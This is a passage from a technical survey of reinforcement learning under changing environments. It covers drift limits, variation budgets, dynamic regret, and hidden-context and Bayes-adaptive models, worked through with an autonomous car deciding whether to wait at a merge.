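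Musavi and Ornik (2026), in *Dynamic Regret in Time-varying MDPs with Intermittent Information*, estimate the snapshot instead of assuming it. Their agent observes the system only at certain times, and each time it fits a sequence of kernels to all its data, with the change between successive kernels capped by a known drift limit. The kernels that fit equally well form an uncertainty set, which the agent projects forward under the same limit. The agent then gives a bonus to uncertain actions, so it uses the set to explore instead of to be cautious. The main loss between updates grows linearly with the time between them and with the speed of the drift.

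*When Should a Robot Replan?* (Musavi, Puthumanaillam and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar bound to decide when a robot with limited energy should measure and replan. On a simulated Mars rover and a small quadrotor, its schedule did better than other schedules with the same number of updates.

Luo and colleagues' method needs no speed limit, but the others take one as known, and past data cannot establish that the limit will hold in the future. If $q$ starts at 0.3 and rises by 0.1 a month, it reaches 0.4 after one month, but a car that assumes a limit of 0.05 a month keeps waiting until month 2. A very cautious limit has a drawback too, because a car that assumes 0.2 a month stops waiting after two weeks unless a new measurement narrows the interval. Even at 0.05 a month, the interval covers every possible value of $q$ by month 14 if it is never updated.

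### Sudden changes

The Lipschitz condition also rules out jumps. Lecarpentier and Rachelson contrast their slow drift with models in which the environment switches abruptly between hidden modes. Luo and colleagues argue that such discrete changes are more realistic, because an ordinary stochastic model of traffic already includes gradual variation.

If commuters learn slowly enough that $q$ never rises by more than 0.05 a month, the widening interval contains their response to the car as it would heavier traffic. But suppose the car used to contest half its gaps, and a software update makes it wait at every merge. Regular commuters notice within a week, and $q$ goes from 0.2 to 0.5. By then the car's interval reaches only about 0.31, so it keeps waiting and earns 0.5 per merge, less than its supposed floor of 0.69 and less than the detour. Even if the traffic counts used to set the drift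 limit were accurate, they only show how $q$ moved while the car followed its old policy.

Raising the limit is a poor remedy, because the upper end of the interval would have to rise by 0.2 in a week to contain this jump, and the car would then stop waiting after half a week even if nobody responded. The condition bounds how much the environment can change in a given time, but the size of a response depends on how much the policy changed, and a policy can change completely in one step. A planner with a widening set makes such changes itself. At month 2 the car switches from always waiting to always taking the detour, although the traffic has changed only slightly.

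Frequent snapshots limit the damage when mistakes are reversible. If the designers measure $q$ every month, they detect the jump at the next measurement, and the car loses 0.1 per merge for a few weeks before it takes the detour. Snapshots don't help an agent that falls off the slippery bridge, because the fall ends the episode before the next one.

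## Variation budgets and the cost of tracking a moving environment

A speed limit breaks down when commuters change their behaviour within a week. A variation budget instead limits the total change over the whole run and leaves its timing open. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2019), in *Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, define one budget for rewards and one for kernels over $T$ steps:

$$B_r=\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\max_{s,a}\big|r_{t+1}(s,a)-r_t(s,a)\big|,\qquad B_p=\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\max_{s,a}\big\|P_{t+1}(\cdot\mid s,a)-P_t(\cdot\mid s,a)\big\|_1$$

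Here $r_t(s,a)$ is the average reward for an action at time $t$, and $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute changes in all the next-state probabilities. The total budget is $B=B_r+B_p$. When $q$ rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the average reward for waiting falls by 0.3, the probability of a cut-in rises by 0.3 and the probability of no cut-in falls by 0.3. The change uses 0.9 units of the budget, whether it takes a year or happens overnight. Returning $q$ to 0.2 later uses another 0.9 units.

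A limit of 0.05 a month rules out the jump to 0.5 but lets $q$ rise and fall forever, so the total change has no bound. A total budget of 0.9 allows the jump once and no change after it. The budget gives little help with worst-case planning, because while the full 0.9 remains, a designer has to allow for $q=0.5$ at the next merge. Methods based on budgets therefore don't compute a floor. The agent keeps learning after deployment, and the theory bounds how much reward it loses in total.

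### Dynamic regret

Dynamic regret is the reward an agent loses compared with following the best policy for each successive environment. Let $\rho_t^*$ be the highest long-run average reward that any policy could earn if the environment stayed for ever as it is at step $t$. Cheung and colleagues define

$$\text{Dynamic regret}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\rho_t^*-\mathbb E\big[r_t(s_t,a_t)\big]\Big)$$

For the car, $\rho_t^*$ is 0.8 while $q=0.2$ and 0.6 once $q=0.5$. If $q$ jumps and the car waits at 50 more merges before it switches to the detour, its regret from the delay is $50\times0.1=5$. Static regret compares the agent with the best single policy for the whole run, which is a weak standard when the best action changes halfway. Cheung and colleagues prove that even an agent that knew all the changes in advance could beat the dynamic benchmark only slightly, by less than their regret bounds.

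### How much of the past to keep

An agent in a changing environment has to decide how much old data to use. Suppose it estimates rewards and kernels from its last $W$ steps. Sampling noise causes an error of about $1/\sqrt W$ at each step, or $T/\sqrt W$ over the run. Old data causes a second error, because every change in the environment distorts the estimates until $W$ more steps have passed, at a total cost of about $BW$. Without constants, the regret is roughly

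$$BW+\frac{T}{\sqrt W}$$

A short window makes the estimates noisy, and a long one makes them out of date. The two terms are equal at $W=(T/B)^{2/3}$, which gives regret of order $B^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. With $T=10{,}000$ and $B=10$, the window is 100 steps and the regret is about 1,000, or 0.1 per step. For the car, 0.1 equals the difference between waiting and taking the detour at $q=0.5$.

The average loss per step is $(B/T)^{1/3}$, so it falls if the run gets longer while the budget stays the same. With $B=10$ and ten million steps, it is 0.01. If $B$ grows in proportion to $T$, the average never falls and the bound is no longer useful. For example, if $q$ keeps moving up and down by 0.05 a month, it adds 0.15 to $B$ each month, or about 0.0036 for each of the car's 42 monthly merges. The bound then allows an average loss of about 0.15 per merge, however long the car drives.

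Better algorithms cannot remove this problem. *Natural Policy Gradient for Average Reward Non-Stationary RL* (Jali, Pathak and colleagues, 2025) cites a lower bound by Mao and colleagues, which shows that every learning algorithm has dynamic regret at least of order $B^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ in some changing environment. *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that regret can grow more slowly than $T$ even when an adversary picks a new kernel for every episode. That result must compare the learner with something weaker than the best policy for each kernel, because no learner can match those policies if the adversary draws each kernel at random.

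### Windows that mix several kernels

A tracking agent also has to explore. Once the car switches to the detour, it no longer observes $q$, so it can't find out that traffic has thinned. Cheung and colleagues' algorithm explores by being optimistic. It builds confidence regions from the last $W$ steps and follows the policy that would be best under the most favourable rewards and kernel in those regions. As old merges drop out of the window, the region for waiting grows until the car tries waiting again. These regions resemble a robust agent's uncertainty set, but the algorithm plans for the best member rather than the worst.

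When a window includes data from before and after a change, the resulting estimate can describe an environment that never existed. In one of Cheung and colleagues' examples, the world has two states and switches three times between two transition kernels. Under either kernel, the right action always takes the agent to the other state in one step. But the agent happens to choose the action that currently has no effect, so it stays where it was in nearly all its data. With a window of 400 steps, crossing from one state to the other takes 101 steps on average under the estimated kernel. Extra data would only narrow the confidence region around this false estimate. This matters because the regret bound for optimistic planning grows with the diameter, the expected time to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect.

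Their remedy is to widen the confidence region for each next-state distribution $p$ by an extra amount $\eta$:

$$\big\|p-\hat p_t(\cdot\mid s,a)\big\|_1\le \mathrm{rad}_t(s,a)+\eta$$

where $\hat p_t$ is the estimate from the window and $\mathrm{rad}_t$ is the usual allowance for sampling error. If the current kernel lies in the widened region, the region contains a model with a small diameter and the usual argument works. If it lies outside, then, unless the sample was unusually misleading, the kernel has moved by more than $\eta$ within the window. The budget limits how often that can happen.

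With the best choice of $W$ and $\eta$, the regret is of order $B^{1/4}T^{3/4}$, times factors for the diameter and the numbers of states and actions. In the worked case this is about 1,800 instead of 1,000. The rate improves to order $(B+1)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ without widening if, for every pair of states, some action leads from the first to the second with at least a fixed probability throughout the run. The merge meets this condition as long as $q$ stays away from 0 and 1.

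### Restarts and unknown budgets

Restarting is a simpler way to forget. At fixed intervals, the agent discards everything it has learned and starts again, and the interval plays the role of $W$. Mao and colleagues' RestartQ-UCB restarts this way and learns action values directly, without a model of the kernel. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues, 2025) gives its regret as order $B^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, which matches the lower bound in $B$ and $T$ up to logarithmic factors.

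Touati and Vincent (2020), in *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes*, give older data exponentially less weight. They also found an error shared by four papers on linear bandits, which are one-step problems whose average reward is linear in known features. The first of the four was an earlier paper by Cheung and colleagues. The corrected proof for sliding windows adds an extra factor of $\sqrt W$ to the bound on the reward lost to old data. The trade-off becomes $BW^{3/2}+T/\sqrt W$, and the best choice of $W$ gives a rate of $B^{1/4}T^{3/4}$ instead of $B^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. Their own algorithm for many-step problems has the same exponents, with episodes in place of steps.

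The best window depends on $B$, which a designer rarely knows. Cheung and colleagues' second algorithm splits the run into blocks and tries a different combination of window and widening in each. A master algorithm increasingly favours combinations that have earned more reward, and the regret is of the same order as with a known budget. Wei and Luo's *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (2021) achieves a better rate. *Non-stationary Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Jin and Lavaei, 2022) describes Wei and Luo's approach as a black-box method that takes a suitable algorithm with optimal regret in a nearly constant environment and adds adaptive restarts to produce one with optimal dynamic regret in a changing environment. Both methods give a good rate for whatever change occurs, but the regret still grows with $B$, so a designer who doesn't know $B$ can't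 tell beforehand how large it will be.

### Recent algorithms and experiments

Full restarts on a schedule waste data, and Nonaka and colleagues tested three alternatives. A partial restart raises each learned value only by the largest change the budget allows. An adaptive restart happens only when recent rewards suggest that relearning would be worthwhile in the time left. A selective restart adjusts only some of the learned values. On randomly generated problems, partial and adaptive restarts together cut RestartQ-UCB's dynamic regret by 74%. On a problem with abrupt changes, designed to be hard to explore, the same combination cut it by 45% and selective restarts cut it by 91%. The selective version used a different base algorithm, which may account for part of its lead.

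Nonaka and colleagues ran each trial five times, on only these two kinds of problem. They also note that adaptive restarts miss any change that leaves the agent's own reward the same. A car on the detour would keep earning 0.6 after $q$ fell back to 0.2, so nothing would trigger a restart.

Jali and colleagues studied policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly in small steps. Their algorithm combines restarts with step sizes that grow with the variation budget, so that old experience loses influence faster in a faster-changing environment. They prove a regret bound of order $B^{1/6}T^{5/6}$, whether or not the budget is known. For the worked case, this is about 3,200, or 0.32 a step. In simulations on a small artificial problem, the method performed about as well as RestartQ-UCB and Cheung and colleagues' algorithm, which have better bounds. Jali and colleagues suspect that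 the gap between the bounds comes from a loose step in their proof.

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (Iten, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to continuous states and actions, such as positions and steering angles. The researchers note that an agent that keeps all its data can become confidently wrong, because its model's uncertainty shrinks with every observation even if the system has changed. The same would happen to the car in a longer pilot.

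Iten and colleagues gradually weakened the motors of a simulated pendulum and two simulated running or hopping robots. An agent that kept all its data accumulated much more regret than agents that reset their data or used a sliding window. They then had a radio-controlled car learn to park by skidding into place, and began reducing its maximum throttle at episode 14. By episode 30, the agent with resets could park, but the one that kept all its data could not. The experimenters tuned the reset periods and window sizes, and the motors and throttle weakened on a fixed schedule regardless of what the agent did. For a reset period proportional to the square root of the number of episodes $N$, their regret bound is of order $(1+B)N^{3/4}$, ignoring a factor for how hard the system is to learn. The bound is therefore informative only if the total drift $B$ grows more slowly than $N^{1/4}$.

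### A worst case around a moving kernel

A cautious agent in a drifting world would ideally estimate the current kernel, draw an uncertainty set around it and plan for the worst member. Let $\mathcal U(P_t)$ be a set of fixed radius around the kernel at time $t$. A theorem for such an agent would bound

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\max_{\pi}\min_{P\in\mathcal U(P_t)}R(\pi,P)-\min_{P\in\mathcal U(P_t)}R(\pi_t,P)\Big]$$

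which is the worst-case value the agent gives up by not knowing $P_t$. Very little work combines a variation budget with a worst case in this way. Zouitine and colleagues define a robust return for drifting kernels, but they limit the speed of drift and not its total. Dam, Panaganti and colleagues (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*, mention changing environments as a reason for caution, yet centre their set on a fixed model. What they call a "robustness budget" is the radius of that set.

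The nearest result is Ding and colleagues' work on risk-sensitive learning. Their agent values a policy over an episode of $H$ steps as

$$\frac1\beta\log\mathbb E\Big[\exp\Big(\beta\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h\Big)\Big]$$

and is risk-averse when $\beta$ is negative, because bad episodes then count for more. At a single merge with $\beta=-1$, this car waits only while $q$ is below about 0.29, instead of 0.4. By a standard identity, the formula also equals the worst average reward when an adversary may distort the probabilities but pays a penalty for doing so, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The agent is thus cautious about departures from the current kernel, although it has no uncertainty set and no floor.

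Ding and colleagues prove a dynamic regret bound of order $B^{1/3}M^{2/3}$ over $M$ episodes, using periodic restarts when the variation budget $B$ is known and change detection when it isn't. The bound also contains a factor $e^{|\beta|H}$, which is about 22,000 for $\beta=-1$ and $H=10$ steps. Their lower bound also grows exponentially, but with a smaller exponent, so a better algorithm could reduce the extra regret from caution but not eliminate it.

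A variation budget alone cannot guarantee a performance floor at every step. If the agent knew that its estimate was within $\varepsilon$ of the current kernel, it could enlarge the uncertainty set's radius by $\varepsilon$ and keep the guarantee. But the kernel may have just jumped, and the budget allows a single jump to use all the remaining variation, so it gives no smaller bound on $\varepsilon$ at any particular step.

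### Safety constraints and average performance

Some designers state safety as a separate requirement instead of building it into the reward. In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent maximises reward subject to a minimum expected total of a second quantity, such as distance kept from other cars. *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (Ding and Lavaei, 2023) lets the rewards, the constraints and the kernel all drift within known budgets. Its algorithm penalises falling short of the constraint, adjusts the penalty as it learns, and restarts its estimates periodically. It also needs a budget for how much the optimal policy changes.

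They measure safety by the total violation over $M$ episodes,

$$\Big[\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(b_m-V_{g}^{\pi_m,m}\big)\Big]_+$$

where $b_m$ is the required level in episode $m$, $V_g^{\pi_m,m}$ is the expected level under the agent's policy, and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative totals by zero. If some policy meets every constraint with a known margin to spare, regret and violation are both of order $B^{1/3}M^{2/3}$, with a factor that grows as the margin shrinks. Without that margin, the agent must know how much the constraints and kernel vary between restarts. For problems with finitely many states and actions, the designer can then choose between regret of order $M^{2/3}$ with violation of order $M^{5/6}$, and order $M^{3/4}$ for both.

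Because the bracket surrounds the whole sum, safe episodes can cancel out unsafe ones. An agent that exceeds the required level by 0.01 in 90 episodes and misses it by 0.09 in the next ten has a total violation of zero. Ding and Lavaei justify the measure with supply chains and energy systems, where a surplus can make up for an earlier shortage. They also cite collision avoidance in autonomous driving as a motivation, but safe driving at other times does not make up for a crash.

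For similar reasons, low dynamic regret does not guarantee safety. A regret of 1,000 over 10,000 steps may mean losing 0.1 at every step, or losing 1 at each of 1,000 consecutive steps. Regret can also be zero when performance is poor. If $q$ rises to 1 and congestion cuts the detour's reward to 0.3, a car that takes the detour incurs zero regret but earns only 0.3 per merge.

The proofs also assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Cheung and colleagues require that under every kernel the agent can get from any state to any other in a bounded expected time. In episodic analyses, a new episode begins after each failure. The machine that breaks for good violates Cheung and colleagues' condition, and so does any crash that ends the car's run. An optimistic agent makes such failures more likely because it deliberately tries actions whose results are uncertain. A regret bound is therefore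 not enough to ensure that a deployed policy is updated safely.

### Change that the agent does not cause

These bounds treat $B$ as a property of the environment. Cheung and colleagues explicitly assume that rewards and transition probabilities "vary (independently of the policy)" over time. If commuters react to the car, the learner's updates add to $B$, so $B$ also depends on the algorithm.

The benchmark also becomes misleading. Suppose $q$ is 0.2 after the car has spent a month taking the detour, but rises to 0.5 once the car has spent a few weeks waiting at merges. At the end of the month on the detour, $\rho_t^*$ is 0.8, the reward for always waiting if $q$ stayed at 0.2. But if the car did wait at every merge, $q$ would rise and its reward would soon be 0.5.

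The designer can sometimes handle a response by adding it to the state. In online advertising, for example, showing the same advertisement too often makes people less likely to click, so Cheung and colleagues suggest including the number of recent displays in the state. The kernel can then stay the same while the state records the audience's fatigue. Likewise, the car's state could include how often it has recently waited. This works if the count determines how drivers behave, but the car normally can't observe what each driver remembers about it.

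## Drift as a hidden variable that the agent infers

The car can't observe what drivers remember, but it can count how often they cut in, which is evidence about what kind of drivers they are. Suppose traffic is either calm or pushy. Calm drivers cut in with probability 0.2 and pushy drivers with probability 0.6, and the designers give calm traffic a prior probability of 0.9. The type of traffic is a hidden context, an unobserved variable that determines which kernel applies.

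At the start, the expected $q$ is 0.24, so the car waits. Then drivers cut in at three of the first four merges. Bayes' rule gives

$$\Pr(\text{pushy}\mid\text{record})=\frac{0.1\times0.6^3\times0.4}{0.1\times0.6^3\times0.4+0.9\times0.2^3\times0.8}=0.6$$

The expected $q$ is now $0.4\times0.2+0.6\times0.6=0.44$. At the next merge, waiting is worth 0.56 and the detour is worth 0.6, so the car takes the detour.

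A robust car planning against the same two kernels would take the detour from the first merge, for a guaranteed total of 6 with $\gamma=0.9$. Always waiting yields 8 with calm drivers and 4 with pushy ones, an average of 7.6 under the prior. Even a car that knew the type in advance would average only 7.8. Most of the gain over the robust car therefore comes from the prior, and inference adds at most 0.2 on average. The gain from inference comes from the one run in ten with pushy drivers, where it can save up to 2. However, a car that infers the type is no longer guaranteed 6, because it loses reward to pushy drivers while it is still learning their type.

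### Three models of a hidden context

*An Environment Model for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Yeung and Zhang, 1999) introduced the hidden-mode Markov decision process. It has a fixed number of modes, which share the same states and actions but each have their own kernel and rewards. The agent never observes the mode directly, and the mode can change at any step, with fixed probabilities that don't depend on the agent's actions. The paper's example is a lift system with a morning rush, an evening rush and quiet periods.

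In a hidden-parameter Markov decision process, the context is a short list of numbers, such as the length and weight of a bat. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris (2013), in *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, assume that these numbers are drawn from a prior at the start of each task and stay fixed until the next, and that the agent knows when a new task begins. They tested the idea on a cart balancing a pole. With 50 observations from a new cart and pole, their model's error in predicting changes in the two velocities was between a sixth and a third of that of a model that pooled all earlier data. Averaged over all four predicted quantities, the two models' errors were almost the same.

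The Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process treats the whole kernel as unknown but constant. Duff (2002) developed computational procedures for it in *Optimal learning*. The agent starts with a prior over kernels, updates it after every transition, and accounts for future updates when it plans. An action with a lower immediate reward can therefore be worthwhile because of what it reveals about the kernel.

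| Model | Hidden context | When the context changes | Does planning include the value of learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-mode | One of a fixed number of modes | At any step, without notice | Yes, if the agent plans over its beliefs |
| Hidden-parameter | A short list of numbers | Between tasks, with notice | Only if the agent plans over beliefs instead of using a single estimate |
| Bayes-adaptive | The whole kernel, sometimes also the rewards | Never | Yes |

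The value of learning can reverse the decision at the merge. After three cut-ins in four merges, the car above took the detour because it compared only the rewards at the next merge. Suppose instead that it waits once more, then always waits if nobody cuts in and always takes the detour if somebody does. A clear merge would lower the probability of pushy drivers to 0.43, and always waiting would then be worth 6.29. The plan is therefore worth $0.56+0.9\,(0.56\times6.29+0.44\times6)\approx6.10$, more than the 6 from taking the detour immediately, so a Bayes-adaptive car would wait.

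If a driver cuts in at that merge too, the probability of pushy drivers rises to 0.82, and the Bayes-adaptive car also takes the detour. It then keeps taking the detour, because it gets no more evidence and its model assumes that drivers never change. If the traffic is in fact calm, the car loses 0.2 per merge for the rest of the run.

### How a belief makes the environment fixed

Let $b_t(m)$ be the agent's probability that mode $m$ is in force, $P_m$ the kernel in that mode, and $x_{mn}$ the probability of switching from mode $m$ to mode $n$. After each transition, the new belief is

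$$b_{t+1}(n)\ \propto\ \sum_m b_t(m)\,P_m(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\,x_{mn}$$

The right-hand side depends on the current state and belief, the action and the next state, but not on the date. The pair $(s,b)$ therefore has a transition rule that never changes, even while the mode does. If the rewards are known, the ordinary Bellman equation applies to this pair:

$$v(s,b)=\max_a\sum_{s'}\Big(\sum_m b(m)P_m(s,a,s')\Big)\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s',b')\big]$$

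where $b'$ is the updated belief. An agent that looks only at $s$ sees a kernel that drifts. To an agent that also tracks $b$, the morning rush is a movement from one part of a larger state space to another. If the context never changes, $x_{mm}=1$ for every mode and the first equation reduces to Bayes' rule.

As Choi and colleagues point out, an agent that only tracks changes has to relearn a mode every time it returns. A hidden-mode agent keeps what it has learned about each mode, so it only has to identify which one has returned.

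The switching probabilities matter even when changes are rare. Suppose the car assumes a fixed context, meets calm drivers at 100 merges, and then all traffic turns pushy. On average, each calm merge lowers the log-odds of pushy drivers by 0.33 and each pushy one raises them by 0.38. The car needs about 93 more merges before it takes the detour, and loses about 19 in undiscounted reward. If it instead assumes a 1% chance per merge that calm traffic turns pushy and a 9% chance that pushy traffic turns calm, its belief stays less extreme and it reacts after roughly a dozen merges. These switching probabilities also lead it to return from the detour. If the car starts taking the detour with a belief of 0.6 that traffic is pushy, and compares only rewards at the next merge, it tries waiting again after three detours, because its belief has by then fallen to 0.46.

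Planning over the larger state space takes a lot of computation. A belief is a list of continuous probabilities, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. The structure of hidden modes does make the model easier to learn. In a small traffic-light problem with three modes, eight states and two actions, Choi and colleagues' model has 393 parameters, while a general model with a partly hidden state has 1,152. In larger tests, their algorithm learned models with several hundred states and a few modes, while the algorithm for the general model did not finish in a reasonable time.

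### Learning to infer the context

For larger problems, researchers train neural networks to do the inference. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) trains an agent on many environments drawn from one distribution. One network reads the history and outputs a belief, which is a probability distribution over a short vector representing the context. During training, another network predicts past and future transitions and rewards from that vector, so the vector has to carry information about the environment. The policy receives the state and the whole belief, so the agent can act differently when it is unsure of the context. After training, the weights stay fixed and the agent adapts only by updating its belief.

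On a five-by-five grid with a hidden goal, VariBAD searched cells it had not yet ruled out, and from its third attempt it did as well as an agent that knew the goal. Exact Bayes-optimal behaviour needed two attempts. Posterior sampling, which picks one plausible environment at random and acts as if it were the real one, needed six. On four simulated-robot tasks, only VariBAD and RL², an earlier method that also relies on a network's memory, adapted within the first episode.

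VariBAD assumes that the context stays fixed within a task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity* (Xie, Harrison and Finn, 2020) lets it change from one episode to the next. Its agent, LILAC, infers a context vector from each completed episode. A recurrent network learns how these vectors change between episodes, predicts the next one before each new episode, and passes it to the policy. LILAC earned higher and steadier returns than three standard algorithms in four environments, including a running robot with changing wind and target speed, and a walking robot with a changing payload.

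In another test, a robot arm had to reach a hidden goal that moved around a circle by 0.2 to 0.8 radians per episode. LILAC's performance barely depended on the speed. No variation budget would give a useful regret bound for such steady movement, but LILAC coped because the movement followed a simple rule. It would have less to learn from a slow drift with no pattern. LILAC also keeps one prediction for the whole episode, so it can't react to a change partway through. Xie and colleagues ran each algorithm with only three random seeds.

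Later methods keep the hidden vector and change how they model or use it. *Wavelet Predictive Representations for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is one of several methods that focus on predicting how the vector evolves. *Ada-Diffuser* (2026) infers explicit hidden variables for planning with diffusion models, which generate plans by gradually removing noise. The kind of inference VariBAD uses can collapse, giving different environments nearly the same vector. *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (2025) addresses this weakness.

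*BAPR* (2026) relies on more prior knowledge, because it assumes a known family of changes to the controlled system. It tracks which change is in force using a filter that assumes contexts tend to persist, and uses the result to transform the inputs and outputs of a single policy. The paper describes its belief as a statistic for making decisions, not as calibrated probabilities. The belief may help the agent choose good actions, but a designer could not use it to state how likely the agent is to be wrong.

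Large sequence models can also adapt without changing their weights by using the record of past interactions in their input. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, survey this work and stress that evidence from a context that has ended can mislead the agent, but may become useful again if that context recurs. They argue that average return is a poor test of adaptation and that researchers should measure recovery after a change and sensitivity to outdated history.

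### Containment as a condition on the prior

A hidden-context agent replaces the uncertainty set with a set of contexts and a prior over them. Let $w(c)$ be the prior probability of context $c$, and let $B$ be the agent's average loss under the prior compared with an agent that knows the context. No loss can be negative, so the loss in any one context is at most

$$\frac{B}{w(c)}$$

For the always-waiting car, $B$ is 0.2, and the Bayes-adaptive car's $B$ cannot be larger. Pushy drivers have a prior probability of 0.1, so the Bayes-adaptive car's loss with them is at most $0.2/0.1=2$. The bound grows as the prior probability shrinks, and there is no bound for a context with probability zero. Containment is therefore still required, in the sense that the prior's support (the contexts it gives positive probability) must include the real context.

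A low prior is much less harmful than a prior of zero. If the designers gave pushy drivers a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.1, the car would need about 18 merges with them, instead of about six, before it took the detour. With a prior of zero, it would never take the detour, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood. The harm from leaving out a context depends on which other contexts the car considers. If the real $q$ is 0.5, a car that considers 0.2 and 0.6 eventually settles on 0.6 and correctly takes the detour. A car that considers only 0.1 and 0.3, the ends of the pilot's interval, settles on 0.3 and always waits.

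Learned methods have the same limitation, but it comes from their training environments rather than a prior. Zintgraf and colleagues warn that outside the training distribution, VariBAD's inference will be wrong and its policy will not have learned to use the resulting belief.

### Cautious planning over contexts

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, combine beliefs about the context with a worst case. Their agent maximises the conditional value at risk at level $\alpha$, which is the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. They prove that this equals the average return against an adversary who can make bad contexts, and bad transitions within each context, more likely, but can multiply the probability of any complete outcome by at most $1/\alpha$.

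With $\alpha=0.5$, for example, the adversary can double the probability of a cut-in at the first merge from 0.24 to 0.48. Waiting at that merge is then worth 0.52, so the cautious car takes the detour. But the adversary only multiplies probabilities, so a context with a prior of zero keeps a probability of zero however small $\alpha$ is.

Their planner searches a tree of possible actions, adversary moves and outcomes. In one test, a simulated car chose a route without knowing how long each type of road took. The planner with $\alpha=0.03$ averaged a score of 23.51 over its worst 3% of journeys, against 5.56 for a Bayes-adaptive planner that maximised the mean. Its average over all journeys was lower, at 29.56 against 50.16, and it needed about 256 seconds of computation per journey instead of 74. Rigter and colleagues drew the true road conditions from the planner's prior in all 2,000 trials,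 so the results show the benefit of caution when containment holds but provide no evidence about what happens when the prior is wrong.

*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the hidden context for another kind of caution. In its driving problem, the context includes traffic density and the aggressiveness of other vehicles. The method predicts how much the agent will have to adapt to the coming change, and if the agent cannot adapt that much in time, the method restricts its actions.

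Hidden contexts also give offline agents a reason to adapt after training. In *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022) observe that a fixed dataset usually fits many environments, so the real environment's identity is a hidden context even if the agent can see the environment's whole state. They prove that the policy that does best on average over these environments generally depends on what the agent has seen since deployment, and that the best memoryless policy can do far worse. In their example, an agent must leave a room with four doors, and an image indicates which one is unlocked. A memoryless agent that misreads the image can keep pushing the same locked door, however pessimistic its training was.

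The APE-V algorithm trains several value functions and a policy that takes a weight for each one as input. After every transition, it lowers the weight of value functions whose predictions were poor. After training on 1,000 computer-generated mazes, it solved 79% of new ones, while a conservative version solved 75%. After training on 200, it solved 31%, compared with 23% for the conservative version. The difference after 1,000 mazes is weak evidence of an advantage, because there were four runs and the standard errors were as large as four percentage points.

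APE-V gained little on standard simulated-robot data, and in one case it did worse than the pessimistic method it built on. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that those datasets are rarely consistent with several distinct hypotheses. Reweighting the value functions also cannot help if none of them fits a changed environment.

In *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to environments that change after data collection. They want offline training to preserve some probability of trying actions the data don't cover, so that the agent can later discover whether those actions have become useful. At the merge, this would mean occasionally leaving the detour to see how the drivers now behave. Where a single mistake can end the run, such checks need the same kind of safeguards as updates after deployment.

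### Other agents as the hidden context

An agent can treat other people's strategies as its hidden context. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) describes methods that keep a belief over a hypothesised set of opponents. This works well if each opponent keeps one strategy long enough for the agent to recognise it and that strategy is in the set. It also works if opponents change for reasons unrelated to the agent, as when weekend drivers replace commuters.

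Opponents who learn are harder to model with hidden modes. *Multi-Agent Informational Learning Processes* (2020) gives two objections. The number of modes would be enormous, because every combination of the other agents' policies creates a different environment, and the modes might change too often to identify.

A third difficulty remains even when the environment switches slowly between two modes. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (2023) points out that methods based on hidden modes and hidden parameters have mostly assumed that change is passive, meaning that the agent's past actions do not influence it. Suppose that if the car waits at more than half its merges one week, drivers are pushy the next week, and otherwise they are calm. At the end of each week, the car learns which type of driver it faced and expects the same type the following week.

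The car waits through a calm first week and earns 0.8 per merge. In the second week it waits again, but drivers are now pushy and it earns 0.4. It takes the detour in the third week, and also in the fourth, when drivers are calm again but the car has not detected the change. It then goes back to waiting, and the cycle repeats. The average is 0.6 per merge, no better than always taking the detour. A car that waited at every other merge would keep drivers calm and earn 0.7.

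The car's prior covers both types of driver, but its model wrongly assumes that the type changes independently of what the car does. A method like LILAC might learn to predict the four-week cycle, but the prediction would fail once the car used it. If the car correctly expected pushy drivers in the sixth week and took the detour, drivers would be calm in the seventh, whereas under the old cycle they would still be pushy.

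Choi and colleagues recognised that an agent's actions might affect the mode, and suggested letting the switching probabilities depend on those actions. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) formally allows this for a partner's strategy, which may change depending on the state and both agents' actions. In the equations above, $x_{mn}$ becomes $x_{mn}(s,a)$. The pair $(s,b)$ again has a fixed transition rule, and planning accounts for waiting now making pushy drivers more likely later. For the weekly example, the state must also record how often the car has waited that week.

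The prior must then cover how drivers might respond, as well as the rates at which they might cut in. If their behaviour can depend on whether the car waited at each of its last ten merges, there are $2^{10}=1{,}024$ histories, and a response rule assigns a rate to each. Even with two possible rates, there are $2^{1024}$ rules. A designer has to rule out or group together nearly all of them before the car can learn which one applies, and the real rule may be among those excluded.

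Making the switching probabilities depend on actions also does not help if people respond before the agent acts. Suppose the manufacturer announces that its next software version will always wait, and commuters change their habits on the day of the update. The car's past actions did not cause the change, so no rule based on them can predict it. The commuters' behaviour depends on the car's policy, which is not part of the state or the belief.

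## The Lucas critique: when policy changes the model used to choose it

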